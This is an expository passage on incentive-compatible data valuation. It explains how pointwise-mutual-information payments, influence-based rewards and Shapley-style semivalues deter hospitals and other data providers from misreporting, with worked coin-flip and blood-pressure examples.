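Their lower limit falls as the number of records grows, because large datasets can contradict each other more strongly. This leaves little money for rewarding honesty. Suppose again that the share of patients with heart disease is either 20% or 50%, with equal prior probability, and that three hospitals hold 300, 200 and 200 patients. The upper limit is then 0.69 and the lower limit is about −643.

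An honest hospital's expected score in this model cannot exceed 0.69, and a hospital that submits nothing scores zero. If the maximum payment is $100, the honest hospital earns at most 11 cents more. The lower limit on scores is cautious, since the worst possible score is about −187, but using that score as the limit would still make the difference at most 37 cents. Mechanism 1 is truthful in this case, but the extra payment for submitting real data instead of nothing would not cover the cost of preparing it.

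### When misreports strictly lower the payment

Chen and colleagues use the word *sensitive* for a payment rule under which every report that leads to a wrong posterior has a strictly lower expected payment. They regard sensitivity as only a step towards their ideal, a rule that would pay strictly less for any dataset other than the true one. Under conditional independence, however, false datasets that give the right posterior do no harm to the joint model, because

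$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_n)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_i p(\theta\mid D_i)}{p(\theta)^{\,n-1}}.$$

If every party's report gives the right posterior, the combined posterior is right as well.

Mechanism 1 is sensitive only if the other parties' data can distinguish between different posteriors. Suppose the share of sick patients could be 20%, 35% or 50%, and the only other hospital reports a single patient. A hospital that is certain the share is 35% expects that patient to be sick with probability 35%, and so does a hospital that considers 20% and 50% equally likely. A hospital with either belief could therefore submit data that supports the other belief without lowering its expected payment. If the other hospital reports two patients, the predictions differ, because the chance that both are sick is 12.25% under the first belief and 14.5% under the second.

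The general condition uses a matrix $Q_{-i}$ with a row for every dataset that the others might hold and a column for every candidate value of $\theta$. Each entry is the probability $p(\theta\mid D_{-i})$. Mechanism 1 is sensitive if, for every party $i$, the rank of this matrix equals the number of candidate values, $|\Theta|$. A matrix of this rank maps no non-zero vector to zero. Two different posteriors therefore cannot earn the same score against every possible dataset, because the difference between them, with each entry divided by the prior, would be such a vector.

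For 400 patients with yes-or-no diagnoses, this matrix has 2⁴⁰⁰ rows, which is far too many to check. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a simpler condition that uses the corresponding matrix $G_j$ for a single record:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\mathrm{rank}_k(G_j)-1\big)N_j+1\;\ge\;|\Theta|$$

$N_j$ is the number of records that party $j$ holds, and $\mathrm{rank}_k$ is the largest number $r$ such that any $r$ columns are linearly independent. If different parameter values always lead to different distributions of records, this rank is at least two, so it is enough for the other parties to hold $|\Theta|-1$ records in total. For a model with 100 candidate parameter values, that is 99 records, which most groups of hospitals could supply.

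The coin's probability of heads has infinitely many possible values, so this count does not apply. Chen and colleagues prove separately that the mechanism is sensitive for coin flips, but their proof compares the report with peer datasets of three different sizes. It does not cover a peer who always has one flip, which is why A could duplicate its head and tail without reducing its payment. Two flips from B are enough to make the mechanism sensitive, because two averages completely identify each possible posterior.

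Sensitivity guarantees a loss, but not a large one. Chen and colleagues state that the loss is at least

$$e_i\cdot\frac{B}{n(R-L)}$$

times the distance between the honest and the false posterior. Here $e_i$ is the smallest singular value of a matrix that holds the probability of each possible peer dataset under each parameter value, and it measures how clearly the others' data separate those values. The steps of their proof support only a weaker bound, in which both $e_i$ and the distance are squared. Under that bound, halving a distortion cuts the guaranteed loss to a quarter. Small lies are therefore cheap, especially when the range from $L$ to $R$ is wide.

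### The correction for normally distributed data

Chen and colleagues also considered a mediator who wants to estimate an average, such as mean blood pressure, from normally distributed readings with a known spread. They concluded that PMI depends only on how many readings each party submits. If that were true, a hospital could add 5 to every reading without changing its payment.

Zheng, Qi and colleagues showed that this conclusion is wrong. In the formula for PMI, Chen and colleagues used a normalising factor that depends only on the posterior's variance, but the correct factor also depends on its mean. In a simulation by Zheng, Qi and colleagues, the expected score was highest at the true mean and fell as the reported mean moved away from it.

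The KL formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose a misreport moves the posterior mean by $\delta$ without changing the number of readings. The expected score then falls by

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\,(s^2+\sigma^2/m)},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the party's posterior, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual readings and $m$ is the number of readings that the others hold. Take a prior with a standard deviation of 10, individual readings with a standard deviation of 20, and a hospital with 100 patients. If it adds 5 to every reading, its posterior mean moves by 4.8. Its expected score falls by 1.47 if the other hospitals have 100 readings in total, but by only 0.03 if they have one.

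The correction helps truthfulness but creates a problem for payment. Chen and colleagues derived their limits $L$ and $R$ for this model from the same mistaken formula. The correct score has no upper or lower limit, because a normal distribution allows arbitrarily large readings. A mediator would have to restrict the range of readings it accepts before using Mechanism 1.

### Paying one day late

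Mechanism 2 avoids the search for limits, but it requires each party to submit a new dataset every day. Each day also has a new value of $\theta$, independent of the previous day's. The mediator pays for one day's data after receiving the next day's.

The delay lets the mediator compare a party's data with the others' data from both the same day and the next day. Data from the same day share the same $\theta$, so their agreement is meaningful, but any agreement between data from different days is a coincidence. The payment therefore rises when the party's data agree with the others' data from the same day and falls when they agree with the others' data from the next day. A party that sends the same popular answer every day gains nothing from it.

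Write $K$ for the ratio inside the PMI logarithm. The score for day $t-1$ is

$$s_i=f'\!\left(\frac{1}{K\big(D_i^{(t-1)},D_{-i}^{(t)}\big)}\right)-f^*\!\left(f'\!\left(\frac{1}{K\big(D_i^{(t-1)},D_{-i}^{(t-1)}\big)}\right)\right).$$

Here $f$ is a convex function, $f'$ is its slope, and $f^*(y)=\sup_x\,(xy-f(x))$ is its convex conjugate. The formula comes from a payment that Kong and Schoenebeck designed for repeated forecasts. Chen and colleagues corrected an inverted ratio in that payment.

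Truthfulness follows from a general inequality. For any function $g$ of the others' data, the average of $g$ on unrelated days minus the average of $f^*(g)$ on the same day has a fixed maximum. The function that reaches this maximum is

$$g(D_{-i})=f'\!\left(\frac{p(D_{-i})}{p(D_{-i}\mid D_i)}\right),$$

and this is exactly the function that an honest report produces. A false report produces a different function or, at best, an equally good one. If $f$ is strictly convex, Mechanism 2 is sensitive under the same rank conditions as Mechanism 1, except on the last day.

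The choice $f(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ keeps the score between 0.5 and 1.69 for every model and dataset, so the mediator can rescale it without studying the model first. On the last day there is no later data to compare with, so the mediator uses Mechanism 1 or pays every party the same amount.

The next table shows A's expected payment in the coin example, out of a maximum of 100 dollars. For Mechanism 2, it assumes that B flips a new coin on the second day.

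| A's report | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two heads (honest) | 76.39 | 70.61 |
| One head (one withheld) | 75.37 | 70.21 |
| Four heads (duplicated) | 75.00 | 69.93 |
| Nothing | 68.26 | 68.16 |
| Two tails (altered) | 42.26 | 59.08 |

Mechanism 2 imposes smaller penalties in this case, but its limits stay the same as datasets grow, whereas those of Mechanism 1 can become so wide that its penalties almost disappear.

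Mechanism 2 requires a new $\theta$ every day, which limits where it can be used. If B flipped the same coin on both days, its second flip would no longer be a fair measure of chance agreement, and the mediator would penalise A for real agreement. A's expected payment for an honest report would fall to $66.00, less than the $68.16 it would get for reporting nothing. The mechanism suits a series of separate but similar tasks. Three hospitals that add records to the same model every day could not use it, because the share of patients with heart disease does not change at random overnight.

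### What both mechanisms assume

The mediator and the parties must agree on the prior and on the model that links the parameters to the data. Each party's dataset must also contain everything the party knows about the parameters. Suppose A saw two heads but has also examined the coin and knows it is fair. A thinks B is equally likely to have heads or tails, so it expects an honest report to score −0.144 and would do better to report nothing.

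No payment rule can solve this completely. Zheng, Qi and colleagues prove that honesty can be optimal for a party that knows the true parameters $\theta$ only if every report earns the same expected payment. Once a party knows $\theta$, its own records tell it nothing more about the others' data, so its expected payment for any given report doesn't depend on which records it holds. The guarantee therefore applies only to parties that are still uncertain about $\theta$, and they may still regret their honesty after seeing the finished model.

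Conditional independence is also a strong assumption, as Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate with the start-up example. Suppose the chief executive's sex has no bearing on whether the company succeeds, but Alice and Bob both use it in their forecasts. Their forecasts then agree for a reason unrelated to success, and the organiser cannot avoid paying them for that agreement. Hospitals could also share an irrelevant pattern, for instance if they all used the same faulty instrument. Chen and colleagues advise the mediator either to include such patterns in the model parameters or to remove the affected measurements from the datasets, but both remedies require the mediator to know about the pattern.

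The mediator must also be able to verify each party's identity, so that nobody can collect several payments by submitting datasets under different names.

Finally, the other parties must be honest, or at least submit data that give the right posteriors. The proof compares a party's report with what the others really observed. If the others lie, the party's best response may be to lie as well, and parties that agree on a common lie may all profit. A mediator with its own secret data does not have to rely on the other parties' reports.

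## Paying a party against a test set it cannot see

A mediator that owns some data can use them in place of the other parties' reports. If $T$ is a held-out test set, party $i$'s score is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(D_i,T)=\log\frac{p(T\mid D_i)}{p(T)}.$$

The proof of truthfulness for peer reports still works when $T$ replaces $D_{-i}$. A hospital's payment no longer depends on what its rivals report, so reporting honestly earns it the most on average even if all of them lie. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, not just an equilibrium.

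The hospital has to trust the mediator, because nobody outside can check a payment that depends on secret records. A mediator that wanted to save money could wait for the reports and then choose test patients who contradict them. One that favoured a hospital could show it the test set in advance. The mediator could rule out a late swap, though not a leak, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before the reports arrive. This is a short code that stops matching the file if anyone changes a record.

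The test set also has to come from the same population as the parties' data. If the mediator collected the test records at a clinic that sees only severe cases, a hospital that knows this may expect to earn more by discarding its mild cases. The test set must not contain the hospital's own patients either, because PMI would count the shared records as independent evidence that agrees. The mediator still needs a prior and a statistical model that the parties accept, as it does when comparing them with each other.

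### One parameter value is enough

The score is hard to compute directly. The probability of a whole test set given a hospital's data is an average over every possible value of the parameters. This average has no exact formula even for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no diagnoses. The mediator could sample parameter values and average the test set's probability under each, but the probability of several hundred records under any single value is so small that a computer may round it to zero.

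Zheng, Qi and colleagues found a way to avoid the average. Pick any parameter value $\eta$ that the data do not rule out. Under conditional independence, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\eta\mid D,T)=\frac{p(D\mid\eta)\,p(T\mid\eta)\,p(\eta)}{p(D,T)}=\frac{p(\eta\mid D)\,p(\eta\mid T)}{p(\eta)}\cdot\frac{p(D)\,p(T)}{p(D,T)}.$$

The last fraction is the inverse of the ratio inside the PMI logarithm, so rearranging gives

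$$\mathrm{PMI}(D,T)=\log\frac{p(\eta\mid D)\,p(\eta\mid T)}{p(\eta)\,p(\eta\mid D,T)}.$$

The mediator fits the model to the hospital's data, to the test data and to both together. It then evaluates the three posteriors and the prior at the same $\eta$.

The coin example shows that the choice of $\eta$ makes no difference. Suppose the test set is a single flip that landed heads. As before, the posteriors are $3\theta^2$ given A's two heads and $2\theta$ given the test flip. The posterior given all three flips is $4\theta^3$, and the prior is 1. At $\eta=0.5$ the ratio is 0.75 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.5. At $\eta=0.9$ it is 2.43 × 1.8 / 2.916, which is also 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, the same score as before.

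This works because Chen and colleagues integrate $p(\eta\mid D)\,p(\eta\mid T)/p(\eta)$ over all parameter values, and the combined posterior is the same expression divided by that integral, so dividing the expression by the combined posterior at any $\eta$ recovers the integral. With approximate posteriors, the expression and the combined posterior are no longer exactly proportional, and the score can vary with $\eta$. A mediator should therefore fix $\eta$ before any report arrives, or it could choose the value that minimizes what it pays.

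### The formula for normal distributions

A common approximation replaces each posterior with a normal distribution, centred on the best-fitting parameters. Write $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance matrix of each distribution, with the subscripts 0 for the prior, $D$ for the hospital's data, $T$ for the test data and $DT$ for both. Setting $\eta=0$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{PMI}={}&\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0\,\det\Sigma_{DT}}{\det\Sigma_D\,\det\Sigma_T}\\&+\tfrac12\Big(\mu_0^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\mu_{DT}^\top\Sigma_{DT}^{-1}\mu_{DT}-\mu_D^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\mu_D-\mu_T^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}\mu_T\Big).\end{aligned}$$

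The mediator can work out the combined posterior from the other distributions without training on both datasets:

$$\Sigma_{DT}^{-1}=\Sigma_D^{-1}+\Sigma_T^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1},\qquad \Sigma_{DT}^{-1}\mu_{DT}=\Sigma_D^{-1}\mu_D+\Sigma_T^{-1}\mu_T-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0.$$

In the earlier problem of estimating mean blood pressure, the prior is centred on 130 with a standard deviation of 10, and individual readings have a standard deviation of 20. The hospital and the test set have 96 patients each. Either dataset alone reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 10 to 2, and together they reduce it to 1.43. The first term of the formula is therefore log(10 × 1.43 / (2 × 2)), or 1.27.

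The second term depends on how well the averages agree. In one dimension, it is easiest to measure every mean as a distance from 130. If the hospital's patients average 135, its posterior mean is 4.8 on this scale. If the test patients also average 135, the second term adds 0.12 and the score is 1.39. If the test patients average 131 instead, the second term subtracts 0.88 and the score is 0.39.

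The next table compares the honest report with three misreports, assuming that the withheld half of the patients has the same average as the rest. The last column is an average over all the test sets the hospital thinks are possible.

| Hospital's report | Score if test average is 135 | Score if test average is 131 | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Every reading twice | 1.53 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
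| Half of the readings | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 5 added to every reading | 0.10 | −3.25 | −0.49 |

Copying raises the hospital's score when the test average is close to the hospital's own average, which the hospital can't know beforehand. But in expectation, copying lowers the score by only 0.02, or about 2% of the expected score.

A party can also learn something about the test set from its payment. A hospital that learns its score was 0.39 can work backwards through the formula to find that the test average was either 131 or 139.4. If the mediator used the same test patients again next year, the hospital could tailor its next report to those two possibilities.

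### Releasing part of the test set

A mediator may want to publish some of its test records, for instance to show the parties what kind of data it needs. Zheng, Qi and colleagues also cover this case. Call the published part $T_0$ and the hidden part $T_1$. If the mediator kept paying for the whole test set, the part of the score that depends on the report would be

$$\log p(T_0,T_1\mid D')=\log p(T_0\mid D')+\log p(T_1\mid D',T_0).$$

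The party already knows $T_0$, so it can choose a report $D'$ that makes the first term large. The mediator therefore has to drop that term and pay only for predicting the hidden records, on top of what the published ones already imply:

$$\log\frac{p(T_1\mid D,T_0)}{p(T_1\mid T_0)}=\log\frac{p(\eta\mid D,T_0)\,p(\eta\mid T_0,T_1)}{p(\eta\mid T_0)\,p(\eta\mid D,T_0,T_1)}.$$

In effect, the posterior after seeing $T_0$ becomes the new prior, and the usual proof applies to $T_1$.

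Suppose party A has seen two heads, and the mediator has two test flips and publishes one of them, a head. If the mediator paid for both flips, A would expect 0.449 for an honest report and 0.542 for submitting each of its flips twice. If it pays only for the hidden flip, A expects 0.044 for honesty and 0.032 for duplicating. Honesty is best again, but its expected payment is about a tenth of what it was, because A earns nothing for evidence that the published flip already supplies.

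### How much misreporting costs

In their simulations, Zheng, Qi and colleagues compared the mean score of an honest dataset with its score after three kinds of misreport.

| Misreport | Mean PMI, honest | Mean PMI, misreported | Change | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Copying data | 2.45 | 2.42 | −1% | Rose |
| Adding random data | 2.20 | 2.12 | −4% | Did not rise |
| Deleting data | 2.14 | 1.78 | −17% | Did not rise |

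The scores moved in the direction the theory predicts. A mediator that paid for test accuracy would have rewarded copying. Paying for PMI deters copying, but less than it deters the other cases. If the mediator paid $100 per unit of PMI, a party would lose only about $3 by copying.

They also used PMI to pick the best datasets from several providers. It picked better than the usual method, which trains a model on each dataset and compares test performance. They attribute this to chance features of the records in a small test set, which affect test performance more than they affect PMI.

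### Informativeness and the 2025 revision

In May 2025 the group revised the work and renamed it *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*. The revision shifts the focus from dishonest parties to *data curation* (selecting, cleaning and reweighting records before training). The group now asks whether a curation method makes a dataset more informative or only makes it look more like the test set.

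Chen, Qi and colleagues define "more informative" using an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell introduced around 1950. Dataset A is at least as informative as dataset B if, for every decision that depends on $\theta$ and every way of counting losses, someone with A can do at least as well on average as someone with B. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when one could produce B from A without further information about $\theta$. A hospital that deletes patients according to the colour of their folders can only make its dataset less informative by this ordering, even if the deletions make its mix of folders match the test set.

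Chen, Qi and colleagues call a non-constant scoring function *strategy-proof* if no such method ever scores higher than leaving the data alone. They prove that the mutual information between the curated data and the test set meets this definition. Strategy-proofness is weaker than strict truthfulness, since a method that destroys information may still score as high as leaving the data alone.

The ordering is also partial. If one hospital treats only men and another treats only women, each has the better data for some decisions, so neither dataset is more informative than the other. Mutual information still assigns each dataset a number that a mediator can use to set prices, but Blackwell's theorem does not justify the difference between the two numbers.

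Mutual information is an average of PMI scores over many possible datasets, but a mediator observes only one score. With $k$ independent pairs of party data and test data, the mediator could estimate mutual information by averaging their PMI scores. The expected squared error would fall in proportion to $1/k$, so halving the typical error would take four times as many pairs. This rate does not get worse as records become more complex, but the proof assumes exact posteriors from an exponential family and limits on how extreme the data can be.

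In practice, a mediator that pays hospitals has only one dataset from each and one test set. Chen, Qi and colleagues suggest drawing many random subsets from both and averaging the scores. This is a heuristic, and the convergence result does not cover it because the subsets overlap. They found that the score can fail if the subsets are too small to train a useful model, or so large that they share most of their records.

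### Small models on top of large ones

Bayesian posteriors are practical for small models, but modern image models are large. For CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of photographs, Chen, Qi and colleagues therefore ran each image through a pretrained network with its final layer removed. This gave them an *embedding*, the list of numbers the network computes just before classifying an image. They then trained a Bayesian logistic regression to classify the embeddings, using a normal distribution to approximate its posterior. They needed no pretrained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

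To test the estimates, they built pairs of datasets with known mutual information. For each pair, they drew two correlated proportions and used one in each dataset to set the mix of two image classes. The rank correlation between PMI and the true mutual information was between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three collections, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best rival method reached between 0.63 and 0.77. Averaging over sampled parameters reached 0.61 on MNIST and failed on the photographs, where it always returned zero.

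A good ranking is enough to choose between datasets, but payments also depend on the size of the score. Chen, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the score's absolute accuracy is highly sensitive to the choice of prior. Two mediators with different priors could agree on which hospital has the best data and still pay that hospital very different amounts.

They then compared two ways of removing the same number of images. *Filtering* removed images with wrong labels. *Matching*, the trick described earlier, removed images to make an irrelevant feature as common as it was in the test set.

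| Images | PMI after filtering | PMI after matching | Accuracy after filtering | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured MNIST | +13.59 | −13.96 | +0.31 points | +0.54 points |
| Corrupted CIFAR | +1.53 | −4.68 | +7.29 points | +0.82 points |
| Stylised ImageNet | +20.95 | −2.75 | +2.74 points | +1.00 points |

PMI distinguished filtering from matching in every case, whereas accuracy increased with both. On coloured MNIST, accuracy increased more with matching than with filtering. The gain from filtering does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the experimenters knew which labels they had flipped, and removing exactly those images added information that the dataset did not contain.

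In other runs, they matched the data to the test set by copying images instead of removing them. PMI fell by 0.4 to 2.2 on MNIST and by 0.3 to 0.8 on CIFAR, depending on the prior, while accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

These are averages over thousands of repetitions, and single results must have varied far more. For most priors in the MNIST copying test, the mean of a batch of 1,000 runs varied from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about 1. If the runs were independent, the change in a single run had a standard deviation of about 30, compared with an average loss of about 2. A party that cares only about its average payment should still be honest. But a hospital that submits data once would hardly notice the difference, and it may well care more about the wide spread in its possible payments.

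The chatbot experiment described earlier goes furthest towards large models. Chen, Qi and colleagues built their features from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with about 1.7 billion parameters. For each answer, they computed how the model's parameters would change if it trained on that answer, and compressed the result to 1,024 numbers. A logistic regression on these numbers produced the posteriors.

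The near-identical examples scored 25.8, a random selection 40.5, and a selection spread evenly over different kinds of examples 41.0. Their accuracies on the judgements from Reddit followed the same order, but three selections would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and the accuracies differed by only half a percentage point.

The score in these experiments measures what a small classifier learns from a dataset, using features that a larger network has already learned. None of the experiments computed a posterior over the parameters of a large model. The image datasets in the filtering and matching tests had between 80 and 480 images, and each score in the chatbot experiment came from samples of 1,000 examples. If a false record has nearly the same embedding and label as a real one, the classifier learns the same thing from both and PMI barely changes, even if a large model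 would learn from the difference. The proof of truthfulness covers the classifier, and the chatbot experiment is only weak evidence that the result extends to the large model.

### Paying for a reduction in test loss

A mediator without an agreed prior can use its test set more simply. In the scheme of Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, each contributor supplies one record and earns money in proportion to its *influence*, the amount by which it reduces the model's loss on the test set:

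$$\mathrm{infl}(z_j)=R(T,\hat\theta_{-j})-R(T,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on all records, $\hat\theta_{-j}$ is the model trained without record $j$, and $R$ is the average squared error on the test set. This rule is close to ordinary payment for test performance, which a party can exploit if it knows the test set.

Richardson and colleagues prove that an honest report maximises expected influence if the other contributors are honest. Their proof also assumes that contributors expect their measurement errors to average zero and know nothing else about the relationship being modelled. They argue that contributors still have an incentive to report honestly even if the mediator builds the test set from the reports and a fraction of contributors send uninformed guesses.

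Without the assumption that contributors know nothing else, a false report can earn more on average than a true one. Suppose a contributor believes that mean blood pressure is around 130, with a standard deviation of 10, and then measures a patient at 160. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 20, so Bayes' rule raises the contributor's estimate of the mean only to 136. Because the mediator takes a plain average of all readings, the report that minimises the expected error is also 136. If there are ten readings in all, reporting the true 160 raises the expected squared error by 5.8 and lowers the payment accordingly. Under PMI the contributor can safely report 160, because the mediator applies the prior itself.

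Influence payments have an advantage in budgeting. If records arrive one at a time and each earns the reduction in loss that it causes, the payments add up to the total reduction, so the mediator can decide in advance what that is worth. The model has to start somewhere, and without any prior data Richardson and colleagues start it with $Q$ randomly generated points. A record that arrives after $x$ others then has an expected influence of approximately

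$$\frac{2Q^2r}{(Q+x)^3},$$

where $r$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the starting model and those of the model that honest data would give.

Suppose $Q=100$ and the mediator would pay $10,000 for removing the whole error $r$. The first record earns about $200, the 101st earns $25 and the 901st earns 20 cents. Richardson and colleagues consider this decline useful because it rewards early reporting, but it conflicts with their requirement that payments cover the cost of collecting a record. If a blood pressure reading costs $5 to take, contributors whose records earn less than that would do better to stay away or send a guess.

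Retraining the model for every record is slow, so Richardson and colleagues estimate influence from the curvature of the loss. The standard estimate averages zero over the training records, so they add a second-order term to correct this. They also process records in batches. In one version, the mediator scores each record as if it were the only addition to the earlier batches, so it would pay the full amount for each of two copies of a good record in the same batch. This is harmless only if every contributor supplies a single record.

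PMI scores a hospital's whole dataset at once, so copies within it lower the expected payment. It compares each hospital separately with the test set, so the order of arrival does not matter, but the mediator pays a hospital in full for information that another hospital has already supplied.

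## Keeping payments truthful while dividing them fairly

A payment rule can reward honesty and still divide the money unfairly. The clearest case is peer PMI with only two parties. Swapping the two datasets leaves the formula unchanged, so both parties always get the same score, and a hospital with 303 patients would earn as much as a partner with 46.

A held-out test set breaks this tie, but when datasets overlap, a mediator that pays for each dataset by its separate score can pay more for records it already has than for new ones. Sim and colleagues show the problem with records generated from the Friedman function, a standard formula for testing regression methods. One party has 400 records, a second has 300 records of its own, and a third has 250 records that all appear in the first party's dataset. Scored separately against the test set, the third party gets 0.1346 and the second gets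 0.1306. But adding the third party's records to the first party's gives a score of 0.1469, while adding the second party's gives 0.1647.

### Semivalues and the Shapley value

A *semivalue* pays each party for what its data add to the data of others. Suppose three hospitals, North, South and East, pool their records, and North and South treat nearly the same patients. Alone, North's and South's data each score 6, and East's score 5. North and South together score only 7, East with either of them scores 10, and all three score 11.

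The best-known semivalue is the *Shapley value*. A hospital's Shapley value is the increase in the score when it joins the pool, averaged over all six orders in which the hospitals could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | North adds | South adds | East adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North, South, East | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| North, East, South | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| South, North, East | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| South, East, North | 1 | 6 | 4 |
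| East, North, South | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| East, South, North | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

East has the least valuable data on its own but earns the most, because nobody else can supply what it has.

The general formula for a semivalue is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|C|}\,\big[v(D_C\cup D_i)-v(D_C)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all parties, $C$ is a group without party $i$, and $v$ is the score of the group's combined data. The weights $w$ cannot be negative, depend only on the group's size, and add up to one over all groups. With three parties, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to joining nobody, 1/6 to joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 to joining both.

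*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes how other semivalues weight groups differently. The Banzhaf value weights every group equally. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the group of everyone else, so it would pay the three hospitals 1, 1 and 4 units, leaving 5 of the 11 unpaid. Shapley values, by contrast, always add up to the score of the full pool.

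In the Friedman example, the Shapley value reverses the order of the two payments, giving 0.049 to the party with new records and 0.042 to the party with redundant ones. With three parties, the difference between two parties' Shapley values is the average of two gaps: the gap between their scores alone, and the gap between their scores when each joins the third party. Here the gaps are −0.0040 and 0.0178, so the difference is 0.0069. The Shapley value also breaks the two-party tie. When one party has 400 Friedman records and the other 300, their Shapley values are 0.098 and 0.066.

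### What counts as fair

Sim and colleagues call a set of rewards fair if it meets four conditions:

- A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same reward.
- If a party's data add at least as much to every group as they did before, its reward does not fall.
- If they also add more to at least one group, its reward rises.

Every semivalue meets the first three conditions, but a semivalue meets the fourth only if it gives positive weight to every group size. Leave-one-out fails the fourth condition. Paying each party its separate test-set score also fails, because this is the semivalue that puts all its weight on joining an empty group.

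These conditions apply only once the mediator has chosen a score, and Diehl and Wilson argue that this choice is often arbitrary. For example, an ordinary regression with 100 measurements per patient has no unique solution for fewer than 100 patients, so the mediator has to decide how to score small groups. The mediator could use a simpler model for them or treat them as worthless. Both choices leave the final model unchanged, but they can shift credit between contributors, and a biased mediator could search for the version that favours a particular party. A Bayesian model doesn't need a separate rule for small groups because it gives a posterior for any number of records, but for small groups that posterior depends heavily on the prior.

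The conditions also take the list of parties as given. In an example from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, a party raises its Shapley total from 1/2 to 2/3 by registering under two names. Sim and colleagues therefore assume that each party submits only one dataset.

### Fair shares of a truthful score

To make the shares truthful as well as fair, Sim and colleagues compute the test-set PMI, $v(D_C)$, for every group of parties and pay each party its semivalue of these scores.

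The subtraction in the semivalue might seem to threaten honesty, because a party earns more when the groups without it do badly. But its own report does not enter $v(D_C)$. It can influence only $v(D_C\cup D_i)$, the score of the group after it joins. If the party holds $D_i$ and reports $D_i'$, that score falls on average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_C\mid D_i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(T\mid D_i,D_C)\,\big\|\,p(T\mid D_i',D_C)\big)\Big]\;\ge\;0.$$

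This is the earlier argument for a single party, averaged over the data the others might hold. The semivalue adds up these losses with nonnegative weights, so no misreport can raise the party's expected payment. A misreport lowers the expected payment if it changes the predictions for the test set in at least one group with a positive weight. Sim and colleagues state the condition as a change in the posterior, which is enough only if the two posteriors give different predictions for the test set.

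The mediator may care about the parties' ranking rather than the amounts, for instance if it plans to use only the best datasets. Sim and colleagues prove that a misreport lowers a party's own expected semivalue by at least as much as anyone else's, so it cannot narrow the expected gap to a party ranked above. This result concerns averages, so a party that expects to finish just below the cut-off might still prefer a misreport that makes its score more variable.

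Computing exact semivalues requires scoring every possible group. Three parties form eight groups, counting the empty one, and computing the semivalues took about an hour for the slowest model Sim and colleagues tested. Twenty parties form more than a million groups, but the mediator can instead estimate the semivalues from a random sample of them. If the estimates are right on average, honesty still maximises the expected payment.

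### The need for other parties to be honest

Dividing payments fairly weakens the guarantee of truthfulness. When the mediator scores each party separately against the test set, honesty is a dominant strategy. Under a fair semivalue, it is only an equilibrium, because the average in the proof relies on the other parties' reports following the agreed model. Sim and colleagues add this as an explicit assumption.

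In the coin example, A has seen two heads, B has seen one flip, and the test set is one more flip. The next table gives A's expected Shapley value when B is honest and when A knows that B reports the opposite of what it saw.

| A's report | B honest | B reports the opposite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two heads (honest) | 0.100 | 0.192 |
| Four heads (duplicated) | 0.081 | 0.196 |

If B is honest, duplicating costs A about a fifth of its expected payment. If B lies, A gains slightly by duplicating, because the extra heads help outweigh B's false report in the pool. B's lie also roughly doubles A's payment, because A's data now correct an error as well as supply information.

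Sim and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. When one party corrupted its data, another usually still did best by reporting honestly. But when the first party gave wrong outputs for 10% of its Friedman records, the other could raise its Shapley value by submitting three copies of its data.

A mediator can reduce this risk by giving more weight to small groups, which contain fewer potential liars. Sim and colleagues tried this with two versions of the Beta Shapley value. The dishonest party had less influence on the first party's payment, but the rewards also responded less to how much the datasets overlapped. If all the weight goes to the case where a party joins nobody, honesty is again the dominant strategy, but the payments are no longer fair.

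### Caps, floors and budgets

The test-set score has no upper limit, so payments based on it can exceed a mediator's budget. Paying $\min(\phi_i/a,\,B)$, where $a$ is a fixed scaling factor, limits each payment to a maximum $B$, but honest and dishonest reports can then earn the same amount. In one experiment with the Friedman data, Sim and colleagues set the cap at 0.06. A party's Shapley value exceeded the cap both with its honest data and with three copies of every record, so both reports earned 0.06.

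They conclude that a capped rule is still truthful, though not strictly. This is right when both reports are certain to reach the cap, but otherwise a cap can make misreporting profitable. Suppose the mediator scores A's two heads against a single test flip and caps the payment at 0.30. An honest report earns 0.30 if the test flip is heads and loses 0.693 if it is tails, for an average gain of 0.052. If A withholds one head, it earns 0.288 or loses 0.405, for an average gain of 0.114. A does better by appearing less certain because the cap reduces the reward for a confident correct forecast but not the penalty for a wrong one.

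A floor on payments has the opposite effect. Parties would like never to have to pay the mediator, but if the mediator replaces negative payments with zero, a party with no data can report one invented head, earning 0.288 half of the time and losing nothing otherwise. Sim and colleagues note more generally that a guaranteed minimum encourages random submissions. Chen and colleagues' Mechanism 1 avoids negative payments without this side effect because it shifts every score by the same amount.

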